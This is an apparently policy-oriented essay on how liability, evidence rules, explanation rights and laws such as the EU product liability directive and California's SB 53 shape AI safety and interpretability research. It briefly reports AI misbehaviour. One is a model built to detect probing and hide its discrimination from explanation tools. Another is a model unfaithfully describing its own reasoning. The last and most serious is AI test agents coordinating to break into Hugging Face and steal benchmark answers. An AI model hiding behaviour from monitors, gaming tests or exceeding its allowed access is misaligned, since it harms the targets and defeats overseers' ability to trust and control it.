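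A fall in publications is harder to interpret, because developers also withhold research to protect trade secrets or avoid helping attackers. If lawsuits were the cause, publications would fall most on the subjects of active lawsuits, such as the effect of chatbots on suicidal users, and the fall would begin after the lawsuits did. A similar fall in every kind of safety research would suggest another cause.

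## What changes in liability did to research on medical devices, vaccines and aircraft

Economists have measured how liability affects innovation in a few American industries, most of them medical. In theory, liability could discourage innovation by making new products riskier to sell, or encourage it by making safer designs more valuable. Most of the studies compare products or states affected by a change in liability with similar ones that were not. If the two groups had followed the same trend before the change, the change probably caused any gap that opened afterwards.

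The studies count patents, clinical trials, new products or research spending. Only one tries to separate work on safety from other work.

### Moderate and extreme liability

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s, measuring each company's liability by the cost of its product liability insurance. Higher liability costs went with more innovation at low to moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. At the average level in the sample, liability raised research and development (R&D) spending relative to the size of the business by 15%.

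In an encyclopedia entry, Viscusi gives an example of very high liability. The drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four lawsuits over a contraceptive device. The device had annual sales of only $11 million, so Searle stopped selling it.

The main reason to doubt the 15% figure is that it doesn't come from a change in the law. Companies that do a lot of research may sell newer products, which insurers may charge more to cover, so research could be raising liability costs instead of the reverse. It is also unknown whether an AI developer's liability would count as moderate or very high on this scale.

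Malpractice law offers a better test, because some states capped the damages patients could win from doctors and hospitals for pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo's *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) used inventors' addresses to compare medical device patents in states with and without caps. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they report that caps reduced patents for medical instruments by roughly 14%. They argue that doctors who fear lawsuits buy equipment that reduces the risk, and that a cap weakens this demand. The effect was strongest in the fields of medicine where doctors were most likely to face a claim. Caps did not seem to change the number of highest-quality inventions.

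These caps protected the manufacturers' customers, not the manufacturers, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a manufacturer's own liability changes. The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule on the liability of hospitals or banks that use AI models, which might lead them to demand safer ones. But Galasso and Luo found that the fall came mainly from inventors in the states that passed the caps, even though devices can be sold in any state. Inventors may have been responding to doctors they knew, and a frontier developer is unlikely to have such close ties to customers in one state.

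### What happens during the lawsuits

Lawsuits can delay new products without stopping research. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass lawsuits, which involved only 28 of the 2,089 types of device in the data. While a case was active, usually for about seven years, the company was about 40% less likely to apply to the Food and Drug Administration to sell a new device of the type in the lawsuit. Applications from rivals that made the same type fell about half as much. Applications for other types of device did not fall, and applications for the affected types recovered about two years after the litigation ended. Galasso and Luo suspect that companies held back new designs partly because a redesign can help prove that the old product was defective.

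Patenting did not slow down, and companies filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits. Deaths and injuries also made up a smaller share of the problems reported with devices introduced during and after litigation. These findings are the most direct evidence that liability can move research towards safety, although safety patents returned to their earlier level when the lawsuits ended.

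The main doubt is that something else could cause both the lawsuits and the drop in new products. Bad publicity, for example, could both attract lawyers and reduce demand for a device. When Galasso and Luo added their most detailed controls for such trends, the estimated effect fell by half. They then checked the result using two quirks of regulation that affected how likely lawsuits were. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA collected 5.8 million reports of device problems that it did not publish, and these hidden reports did not make lawsuits more likely, whereas public ones did. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review were exempt from many state liability claims, and lawsuits over them became rarer. In both checks, litigation again reduced new products, and the estimated effect was even larger.

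A law that makes AI developers publish reports of their incidents will probably lead to more lawsuits, even if the liability rule stays the same. If a legislature introduces such a law and changes the liability rule at the same time, it will struggle to tell which of them changed research.

### When suppliers withdraw

In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its product failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of raw material for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it over $40 million. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and about 60% of suppliers in an industry survey were also unwilling to supply implant makers.

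*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. It leaves out jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, patents for the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. Patents for the raw materials did not fall, because the suppliers earned nearly all their money in other markets.

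Two facts suggest that patents fell because American companies could not get materials, rather than because patients lost confidence in implants or implant makers feared being sued themselves. The number of implant operations did not drop noticeably, and patents fell more among American companies than among foreign ones, which had easier access to other suppliers.

In 1998 Congress protected material suppliers from lawsuits over implants, as long as their materials were not defective and they took no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting by American implant makers recovered within four or five years. The law may not be the only cause, because implant makers had meanwhile looked for new materials and offered suppliers insurance.

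Galasso and Luo think the same problem could arise in AI and robotics, where start-ups may depend on large suppliers. A frontier developer that earned little from medical start-ups might refuse to sell to them if it had to pay for their mistakes. But protecting the developer as Congress protected DuPont would have a greater drawback, because a developer can study its own model and change it, whereas DuPont knew little about jaw implants and could not have made them safe. The argument for protecting a supplier of computer chips is stronger.

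### Protecting manufacturers from lawsuits

In 1986 Congress set up a fund to compensate people injured by childhood vaccines and protected the manufacturers from most lawsuits. A tax on each dose pays for the fund. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studied this law together with two policies that increased demand. These were a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B and free flu vaccination from 1993 for people on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans.

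Finkelstein compared clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases with trials for 26 other diseases. Each affected disease had averaged about 0.5 trials a year before the policies, which were associated with about 1.2 additional trials a year per disease. This estimate combines all three policies, so it does not isolate the effect of liability protection, though her counts for each disease give some indication of it.

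| Vaccine | Policy | New trials a year, 1983–86 | New trials a year, 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | Recommended for all infants | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Flu | Free under Medicare | 0 | 3 |
| Whooping cough | Liability protection | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | Liability protection | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Polio | Liability protection | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | Liability protection | 0.25 | 0.25 |
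| Average of 26 other diseases | None | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The number of vaccine trials rose clearly after each of the two demand policies. After liability protection, trials rose for two of the four vaccines, but these two rises are not independent evidence, because a trial of a vaccine that combines the two is counted once for each. Trials for the other two vaccines grew less than the average for diseases that no policy affected.

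*What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) analysed liability protection separately and found that it raised production by about 4 million doses a year, but its effect on clinical trials was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Wider Medicare coverage was associated with about three extra trials a year. The data end in 1995 and cover only four vaccines with liability protection, so the study could have missed a small or late effect on trials. The production figures suggest that the 1986 law achieved its main purpose of keeping manufacturers in the market, but the evidence that it led to new research is weak.

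Even the demand policies may have affected only the later stages of research. Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal tests or patents, which come before clinical trials.

In 1994 Congress ended most lawsuits against manufacturers of small aircraft over planes more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) compared planes on either side of that limit and found that accidents became less likely once a plane had passed it. They suggest that owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer rely on compensation from the manufacturer. People harmed by an AI system that someone else is using could not protect themselves in this way, because they have no control over the system. The study did not measure whether manufacturers did more research.

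### Juries and safer machines

Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, argue that juries may punish the makers of automated vehicles even if the vehicles are safer than human drivers. Because an automated vehicle can see and react better than a person, a lawyer can argue after almost any crash that it should have avoided the collision. Marchant and Bazzi also expect juries to be suspicious of exotic technology and to award punitive damages more often and in larger amounts than they have against ordinary carmakers.

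In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian crossing an unlit road in Arizona. A human driver would probably have hit her too, but the vehicle's laser sensor reportedly detected her six seconds before the impact, and Uber had switched off the automatic brakes. In another case, a motorcyclist ran into a self-driving General Motors car in San Francisco. The police blamed only the motorcyclist, but General Motors still settled his lawsuit.

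In an invented example, human-driven cars have 100 crashes that cost $1 million each, and the manufacturer pays for 2 of them. Automated cars have 20 crashes, but juries make the manufacturer pay for 15. Its bill rises from $2 million to $15 million although crashes have fallen by 80%. The manufacturer could still sell the safer cars at a higher price, because drivers and their insurers now pay for 5 crashes instead of 98. But if juries added $10 million of punitive damages to each of the 15 awards, the manufacturer would owe $165 million, more than the total cost of the original 100 crashes.

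Research could then make a company's legal position worse, because a better sensor gives the victim's lawyer a better argument. However, Marchant and Bazzi were predicting what juries would do, and both of their opening cases were settled without a jury verdict. The Uber case is also a poor example of unfair punishment, since the company had disabled a precaution that might have saved the pedestrian.

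### What patents and spending leave out

A company's R&D total includes work on speed, cost and new features, so the 15% increase that Viscusi and Moore found could have been mostly such work. Patent counts also include this work, and many discoveries are never patented. Finkelstein considers patents a noisy measure even for vaccines, because companies and universities patent relatively little of their successful basic research. AI companies can publish safety findings as papers, release them as software or keep them secret, so patents would miss much of the work.

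The conclusion can also depend on how innovation is measured. In the study of device lawsuits, the number of new products fell by 40%, but the number of patents did not fall.

Galasso and Luo identified safety research by searching the titles and abstracts of 114,000 patents for words such as "safe", "reliable", "error" and "failure". About 6.6% matched. This test would be less useful for AI, because a paper on reducing a model's errors may be about ordinary performance. Companies could also add such words once they knew someone was counting them.

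In the implant study, Galasso and Luo checked their computer program by asking graduate students to classify 520 patents by hand. The students identified 23% as implant patents, compared with 19% for the program. For AI, it would help if independent experts graded a random sample of research without knowing which company had done it or whether the law was in force at the time.

Injury reports can't show how risky a product is without data on how much it is used. The FDA's public database contains 10.7 million reports of device problems from 1997 to 2020, but Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients had used each device, so they could calculate what share of reports involved death or injury but not the risk per patient. AI developers can record how often people use their models, and a legislature could ask for those figures.

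### What to record before an AI law takes effect

A legislature that wants to know whether a liability law produced safety research should collect the same information every year, starting well before the law applies.

| Information from each developer | Question it would help answer |
|---|---|
| Money, staff and computing power for safety research, by type of harm | Did the company do more research, or move it from one subject to another? |
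| Published and unpublished studies, graded by outside experts | Did the work produce new knowledge? |
| New safeguards in released models | Did the findings reach users? |
| Serious incidents and amount of use | Did harm become rarer for each use? |
| Lawsuits, settlements and insurance premiums | How much did liability really change? |

The government would have to keep the unpublished studies confidential and out of lawsuits, and use the same definition of safety research throughout.

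Records should begin before the bill is public, because companies may change their plans as soon as they expect a law to pass. Finkelstein chose policies that started at a definite time, surprised the industry, affected only some diseases and were not prompted by new technology. An AI liability law is unlikely to meet all these conditions, because companies usually hear about a bill long before it passes and new technology is often the reason for it.

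Comparing states would not work well either. A frontier developer sells the same model in every state, so a law in one state could change the research behind the model sold in the others. If a law covers only some harms, it would be better to compare each company's research on those harms with its research on other harms.

For example, suppose developers spend $100 million a year on research into the harms a law will cover and $50 million on other safety research. Three years after the law takes effect, they spend $180 million and $75 million. Other safety research has grown by 50%, so spending on the covered harms would probably have reached $150 million without the law. The law therefore appears to account for $30 million of the $80 million increase.

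Even the $30 million might not be additional research, because companies could have responded to the law by moving work from other harms to the covered ones. Suppose they moved $10 million. Without the law, spending on other harms would have reached $85 million, which is growth of 70%, and the same growth would have taken spending on the covered harms to $170 million. The law would then have moved $10 million to the covered harms without increasing total research. Galasso and Luo faced the same problem with implants, because companies could switch to other devices. They calculated that such switching explained at most 17% of the fall, partly by repeating the analysis without the companies that worked on both.

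### Why AI companies may respond differently

The study of device lawsuits had 86,741 observations, each covering one company and one type of device in one year. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so one company's decision to open or close a safety team could hide the effect of a law on total research. Investigators would also need to look at why each company changed its research.

Device companies could also face a lawsuit over one hip implant without slowing work on other types of device. A general-purpose AI model, however, may give medical advice, write software and operate other programs, so a lawsuit over one use could delay changes that would make all its other uses safer. If developers held back new safeguards for the seven years that a typical device case lasts, many generations of models would be released without them.

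Fast growth may weaken the effect of liability. Trout thinks overconfidence is especially common in a young industry with many start-ups funded by venture capital. Founders who underestimate the chance of an accident will also underestimate how much money research could save them. An established manufacturer is more likely to know from its own history what lawsuits cost.

The device and vaccine studies also concern injuries to individual patients, which were common enough to produce claims, so the studies cannot show how a company would respond to liability for a catastrophe that has never happened.

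## Using rules of evidence and explanation to encourage interpretability research

Most liability rules determine how much a developer pays after losing a case, but the law can also determine who has to explain what went wrong. If nobody can tell why a model made a harmful decision, the developer usually benefits, because the victim has to prove the case. Lawmakers can instead make this opacity a disadvantage for the developer. They can let courts presume that a complex product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise, or give people a right to the reasons for decisions that affect them.

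Rules of evidence and explanation should make interpretability more valuable to developers, but only if courts and customers will not accept a cheaper kind of explanation.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the old rules. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) calls it the EU's principal no-fault liability law for harm from AI.

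A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a developer that invents a safer model does not automatically make its previous one defective.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or damage to private data. A patient harmed by a diagnostic model could therefore claim, but not a person wrongly refused a loan.

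The victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once the victim presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understood form.

However, the order covers only evidence that the developer already has. Denmark's draft lets courts order new documents, but only ones that compile or organise existing information, according to a comparison of national laws that the law firm Covington updated in August 2026 (Covington, 2025). A court could not use this power to make a developer do interpretability research.

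The research incentive comes from the directive's presumptions, all of which the developer can try to rebut.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
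| The product was defective, and this kind of damage is typical of the defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the victim shows that a defect or its link to the damage is likely | A defect, the link, or both |

The last row matters most for opaque AI models. The victim must still show that a defect or its link to the damage is likely, because complexity alone does not trigger the presumption. But the developer can no longer win just because nobody understands the model. A developer that never studied its model will also find it harder to rebut the presumption, so developers benefit less from ignorance.

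The EU's Court of Justice had already moved in this direction. The legal directory Chambers cites a 2015 ruling that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. In 2017 the court let national judges infer that a vaccine was defective and had caused an injury from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus.

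A developer can also use the state-of-the-art defence if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Its own ignorance is no excuse. The relevant knowledge includes discoveries made while the product is still under the manufacturer's control, and a developer that can update its model keeps control of it, so it has good reason to follow other people's research after release. But slow progress in interpretability makes the defence easier for every developer to prove, and a company that publishes a better way to find hidden defects weakens the defence for itself as well as for other developers.

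Finland's draft law leaves the defence out, while Covington lists nine countries that have chosen to keep it, including Germany and the Netherlands. A country that allows the defence can still remove it for specific product categories, if it has a proportionate public-interest reason and notifies the European Commission. A government that wanted more interpretability research could consider doing this for medical AI.

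Each EU country has to put the directive into national law, and many are late. At least five of the 27 had done so by early December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania a few months before the deadline, and Wolf Theiss has since reported that Slovakia has done so too. Germany promulgated its law on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania, the new law was still a draft in late November.

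The national laws may also differ in strength. The Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties". This could help victims, although Reed Smith questions whether the directive permits it.

### What Europe lost with the AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, such as negligence. It would have given courts more power to order the disclosure of documents and logs. A victim would still have had to prove fault, for example that a company had broken a legal duty. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) explains that the victim would then have needed to show only that the fault was reasonably likely to have caused the harm. The company would have had to disprove the link.

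The proposal would have directly rewarded companies for making high-risk systems understandable. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) points out that the presumption would not have applied if the company showed that the victim had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. The product directive offers a similar but less explicit reward, because a developer can argue that its model is clear enough for the victim to prove the case without excessive difficulty.

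The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Victims can still sue under national fault-based laws for harms that the product directive leaves out, such as discrimination, but they have no EU-wide presumption to help them. The product directive also exempts a company that has neither placed its product on the market nor put it into service, so it may not cover an AI system that causes damage during testing.

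Some members of the European Parliament want to fill these gaps. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, was already a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed another supporter of new rules, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, about how hard it is to divide responsibility among the companies in an AI supply chain.

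### A patient who waited too long

Suppose a hospital buys a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency. It gives a woman with chest pain a low rank, and she waits six hours while a heart attack damages her heart. She claims €400,000 from the developer.

Her lawyers show that the model ranked men with similar symptoms higher. The court orders the developer to disclose its test results and the log of her case. Her expert still cannot prove that the model ranked her too low because she was a woman, but the evidence makes this likely. The court therefore presumes that the model was defective and that the defect caused the delay.

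A developer with an opaque model could show that it is accurate for most patients, but this is weak evidence about one patient. If the developer could trace the decision, it might find that a nurse had entered a normal result for an abnormal blood test. Anyone with the model can rerun it with the correct result and see whether the patient moves to the top of the queue. Discrimination is harder to rule out, because a model can infer a patient's sex from other data even if the entry for sex is deleted. With good interpretability tools, the developer could find where the model represents sex, suppress that representation and show whether the patient's rank changes.

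The same investigation might instead show that the model had learned to attribute chest pain in women to anxiety. The developer would lose the case but would know what to fix.

Suppose the developer faces 100 claims like this each year, and a defect caused the harm in 60 of them. If the model is opaque and victims have to prove everything, they win 15. If the model is opaque but the court presumes a defect and a causal link, the developer can rebut only 10 of the 40 unjustified claims, so it pays for 90. If the model is interpretable, victims no longer face excessive difficulties in proving their claims, so this presumption does not apply, and they prove 55.

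| Rule | Yearly damages with an opaque model | Yearly damages with an interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Victims must prove everything | €6 million | €22 million |
| Court presumes a defect and causation when proof is too difficult | €36 million | €22 million |

Making the model interpretable costs the developer €16 million a year in extra damages without the presumption, but saves it €14 million with the presumption. The saving grows if the developer uses what it learns to fix defects. The drawback is that a developer with an opaque model pays for 30 injuries its product did not cause.

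### Judges and doctors as customers for explanations

In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the American law professor Ashley Deeks argued that judges should demand explanations of algorithmic decisions. They could work out case by case what kind of explanation each legal setting needs. She expected this to encourage several forms of explainable AI and to give public officials some influence over a technology that private companies had mostly shaped.

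In *Explainable AI under Contract and Tort Law* (2020), Philipp Hacker and colleagues argue that doctors and managers may have to use explainable models to avoid liability, which would create demand for these models. A doctor who can see why a model recommends a treatment is more likely to notice a mistake, so relying on an opaque model could be careless if a good explainable one exists. But they say the law has to weigh explainability against accuracy, because a less accurate model can harm patients too.

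Galasso and Luo's study of malpractice caps supports the idea that professionals' own liability leads them to demand safer products. But a doctor may find it harder to judge an AI company's explanation than to judge whether a surgical instrument is better.

O'Shaughnessy is more sceptical about the value of explanations in court, because they rarely prove that an algorithm caused a particular harm. There were also no widely accepted standards for using explanation methods, so an expert witness would have struggled to argue that a developer broke professional norms by not using them. The developer could reply that the methods were too unreliable to be worth using. Judges can create demand for better explanations, but this does not ensure that researchers will find them quickly.

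### The right to reasons

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Chung and colleagues describe a long dispute over whether this means the reasons for an individual decision or only a general description of the system.

The Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in February 2025, in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it would have to give the information to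 the regulator or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

The court also suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. This explanation helps the customer, but the company can often produce it by rerunning the model with different data, without learning anything about how the model works inside. This kind of right to an explanation may therefore lead to very little interpretability research.

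The AI Act has two further rules for high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough that the businesses using them can interpret the output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

In 2026 the EU postponed many of the high-risk rules. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as lending and recruitment, and from August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. Article 86 began to apply in August 2026, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed part of the Act, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027.

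Americans have had a narrower right for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its rules, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, and cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The rules suggest that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and they allow a lender to give as reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

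This gives exact reasons when the score is a simple sum of points. Suppose the average applicant scores 45 points for income, 30 for length of employment and 25 for credit history, and the pass mark is 80. An applicant who scores 40, 10 and 15 has a total of 65 and fails. The main reasons are short employment, which scored 20 points below average, and a limited credit history, which scored 10 below.

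In a neural network, short employment might count against applicants only if they have also just moved house. An explanation method then has to divide the joint effect between the two factors, and another method may divide it differently. O'Shaughnessy cites research showing that data scientists have no reliable way to choose between methods that give different results.

In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that using a complicated or opaque model did not excuse them from giving accurate reasons for denying credit. It added that explanations based on an approximation of the model might not comply with the law. The bureau had been friendlier to lenders under the previous administration, so companies could not count on either position lasting.

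The American rule is the best long-running test of whether a right to be given reasons changes technology. O'Shaughnessy reports that it has strongly shaped how lenders use algorithms, probably leading them to prefer more interpretable models for important decisions and creating a market for compliance tools. Choosing a simpler model is a precaution rather than research. Developing the tools may involve some research, but their makers can sometimes satisfy a regulator without finding the true cause of a decision.

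### Faithful and persuasive explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what caused a decision, and persuasive if it convinces the people who receive it. Companies usually offer post hoc explanations, which are produced after the decision and can be persuasive without being faithful.

Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to exploit this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP are popular methods that explain a model's decision by giving it many altered versions of the case and measuring how the output changes. The researchers built a model that discriminated by race in real cases but detected the altered ones and applied a harmless rule to them. The methods could then report a harmless factor, instead of race, as the explanation.

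A language model can also give a false account of itself without anyone intending to deceive. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. It combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the one.

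Chung and colleagues expect companies to spend heavily on explainable models to limit their legal risk, even if the models are no safer or more accurate. They warn that the rules could become a box-ticking exercise that gives people a false sense of security. In the hospital example, suppose the developer of the opaque model could spend €1 million a year on plausible explanations that persuaded courts to reject 70 of the 100 claims. It would then pay €12 million in damages, for a total of €13 million. The developer would pay €9 million less than with a truly interpretable model and would learn nothing about the defect.

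Which research the law encourages therefore depends on how well courts can detect bad explanations. A lawsuit offers some protection, because the victim's expert can challenge the developer's account. If the developer says that a blood test caused a patient's low rank, the expert should be able to change the test result in similar cases and check whether the ranks change as predicted. The developer should also disclose every explanation method it tried, so that it can't present only the most favorable one. Someone refused a loan by letter usually has no expert, so persuasive but wrong explanations are a greater danger there.

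### How explanation rules can harm consumers

In *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (2022), Behnam Mohammadi and colleagues questioned whether compulsory explanations benefit consumers. In their mathematical model, two companies compete for customers with different preferences, and a regulator tries to do what is best for society. They found that requiring full explanations of every decision may be unnecessary, and can even leave both companies and consumers worse off. The result is theoretical, and might not hold if the requirement led to better explanation methods.

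Consumers can also lose if companies comply by using less accurate models. Suppose 100,000 people who would repay a loan apply for one. An opaque model wrongly refuses 3% of them, and a simple model wrongly refuses 4%. Switching to the simple model gives every refused applicant clear reasons, but 1,000 more people miss out on a loan they would have repaid.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that this trade-off is common. In a 2019 paper she argued that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones for data with meaningful categories, such as credit or criminal records. If she is right, lenders could often comply with an explanation rule by using existing models, without losing much accuracy or needing much new research. The law would need to encourage new interpretability methods for frontier language models, because no simple substitute can do everything they do.

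### What a court could ask for in late 2026

Interpretability researchers can explain some of what happens in a large model, but not every decision it makes. In 2025 the Anthropic team that studied addition reported that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

Later work suggests that individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, may be easier to understand than most researchers thought. The usual view was that they mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if we count a neuron's positive and negative signals separately. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* found that a neuron rarely contributes two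 unrelated concepts at the same time.

If these findings hold for other models, experts could examine neurons directly more often, which might make an investigation cheaper. But understanding 90% of a model's neurons would not mean understanding 90% of its decisions, because many neurons contribute to each decision and a court needs to know which of them changed the outcome.

A court could reasonably ask a developer to keep the exact version of the model and the inputs to the disputed decision. It could also ask whether the model represented a particular factor, such as a patient's sex, and whether suppressing that representation changed the result. The developer should say how much of the decision its explanation leaves out, and let the other side's expert repeat the test. If a court demanded a complete account of why a frontier model wrote a particular sentence, it would probably get a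 persuasive story rather than an accurate explanation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for government support of interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He noted that opaque AI could not be used for some mortgage decisions because the law required an explanation. He also said Anthropic hoped to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations. This suggests that a duty to explain decisions can give a frontier developer a commercial reason to do the research.

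Amodei thought it was too early to require interpretability tests, because nobody knew what a law should ask companies to do. He wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that they could learn from each other and compete to be more responsible. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, partly to give researchers more time. His company, Anthropic, would look good under a disclosure rule because it does a lot of this research, but his doubt about compulsory tests is consistent with the limits of the methods. Public grants could support work that is still too uncertain for a court or customer to reward.

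The product directive will produce some evidence on whether the presumptions work. Countries must publish final judgments from their appeal courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. The Commission's first evaluation, due by December 2030, must cover costs, benefits and the availability of insurance, but it need not measure research. Independent researchers could use the judgments to count how often developers rebut a presumption with evidence from inside the model, and how often the other side's expert was able to test that evidence. If developers regularly win with explanations that nobody has tested, courts are probably rewarding explanations for being persuasive, whether or not they are accurate.

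## Requiring developers to test, study and publish

Liability can discourage developers from looking for risks, so Ramakrishnan wants the law to make them investigate, with government bodies or neutral outside experts supervising. The table lists several ways lawmakers can write such a duty, roughly in order of how much research each requires.

| Duty | What the company has to find out | Who checks | How to comply without learning anything |
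|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Which dangers it takes seriously and what it will do about them | The public and state lawyers | Describe existing practice in vague terms |
| Run stated tests | How its model scores | A regulator or outside testers | Train the model to pass those tests |
| Meet the state of the art | The best methods available anywhere, and what they reveal | A regulator with its own experts | Copy published methods |
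| Prove safety before release | Enough to convince a sceptical regulator | The regulator, before any sale | Choose easy studies, or call a new model an update |
| Reach a target no one can yet meet | A new technique | The regulator, by measuring the result | Lobby for delay, or cheat on the measurement |
| Spend a fixed share on safety | Nothing in particular | Auditors | Relabel ordinary work |

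The American state laws come first in the table, followed by the European Union's rules. A spending rule comes last because it could pay for the most research, although it requires no result.

### Safety plans in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

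Each company decides which abilities to test for and what result would be too dangerous. The framework must describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", but the law does not name any. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures.

When it releases a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", though it can truthfully report that none were. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, but the public cannot see these summaries. The law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses any that were reasonable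 and made in good faith, so a developer that has not looked for a danger can still say it knows of none.

One clause protects research. If a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, the developer must report the incident, unless it happened in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers can therefore run such evaluations without having to report the deception they find.

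The penalties, however, discourage companies from promising untried research. A company that breaks its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation. If it promises a new interpretability check and can't make it work, it has broken the law, while a rival that promised nothing has not. The maximum fine per violation is also tiny compared with the $5 billion or more that OpenAI reportedly spent on research and development in 2024. A company can also weaken its commitments, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute has warned that many frontier developers are quietly retreating from their safety commitments, according to KQED.

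The first public dispute was about what a developer had meant by the wording of its own framework. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misbehaviour that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.

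Thresholds in a framework can still change what a company does. In August OpenAI said its upcoming model Astra had crossed a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had such thresholds before SB 53 existed, so the pause is weak evidence of the law's effect.

### The incident that nobody had to report

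In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible.

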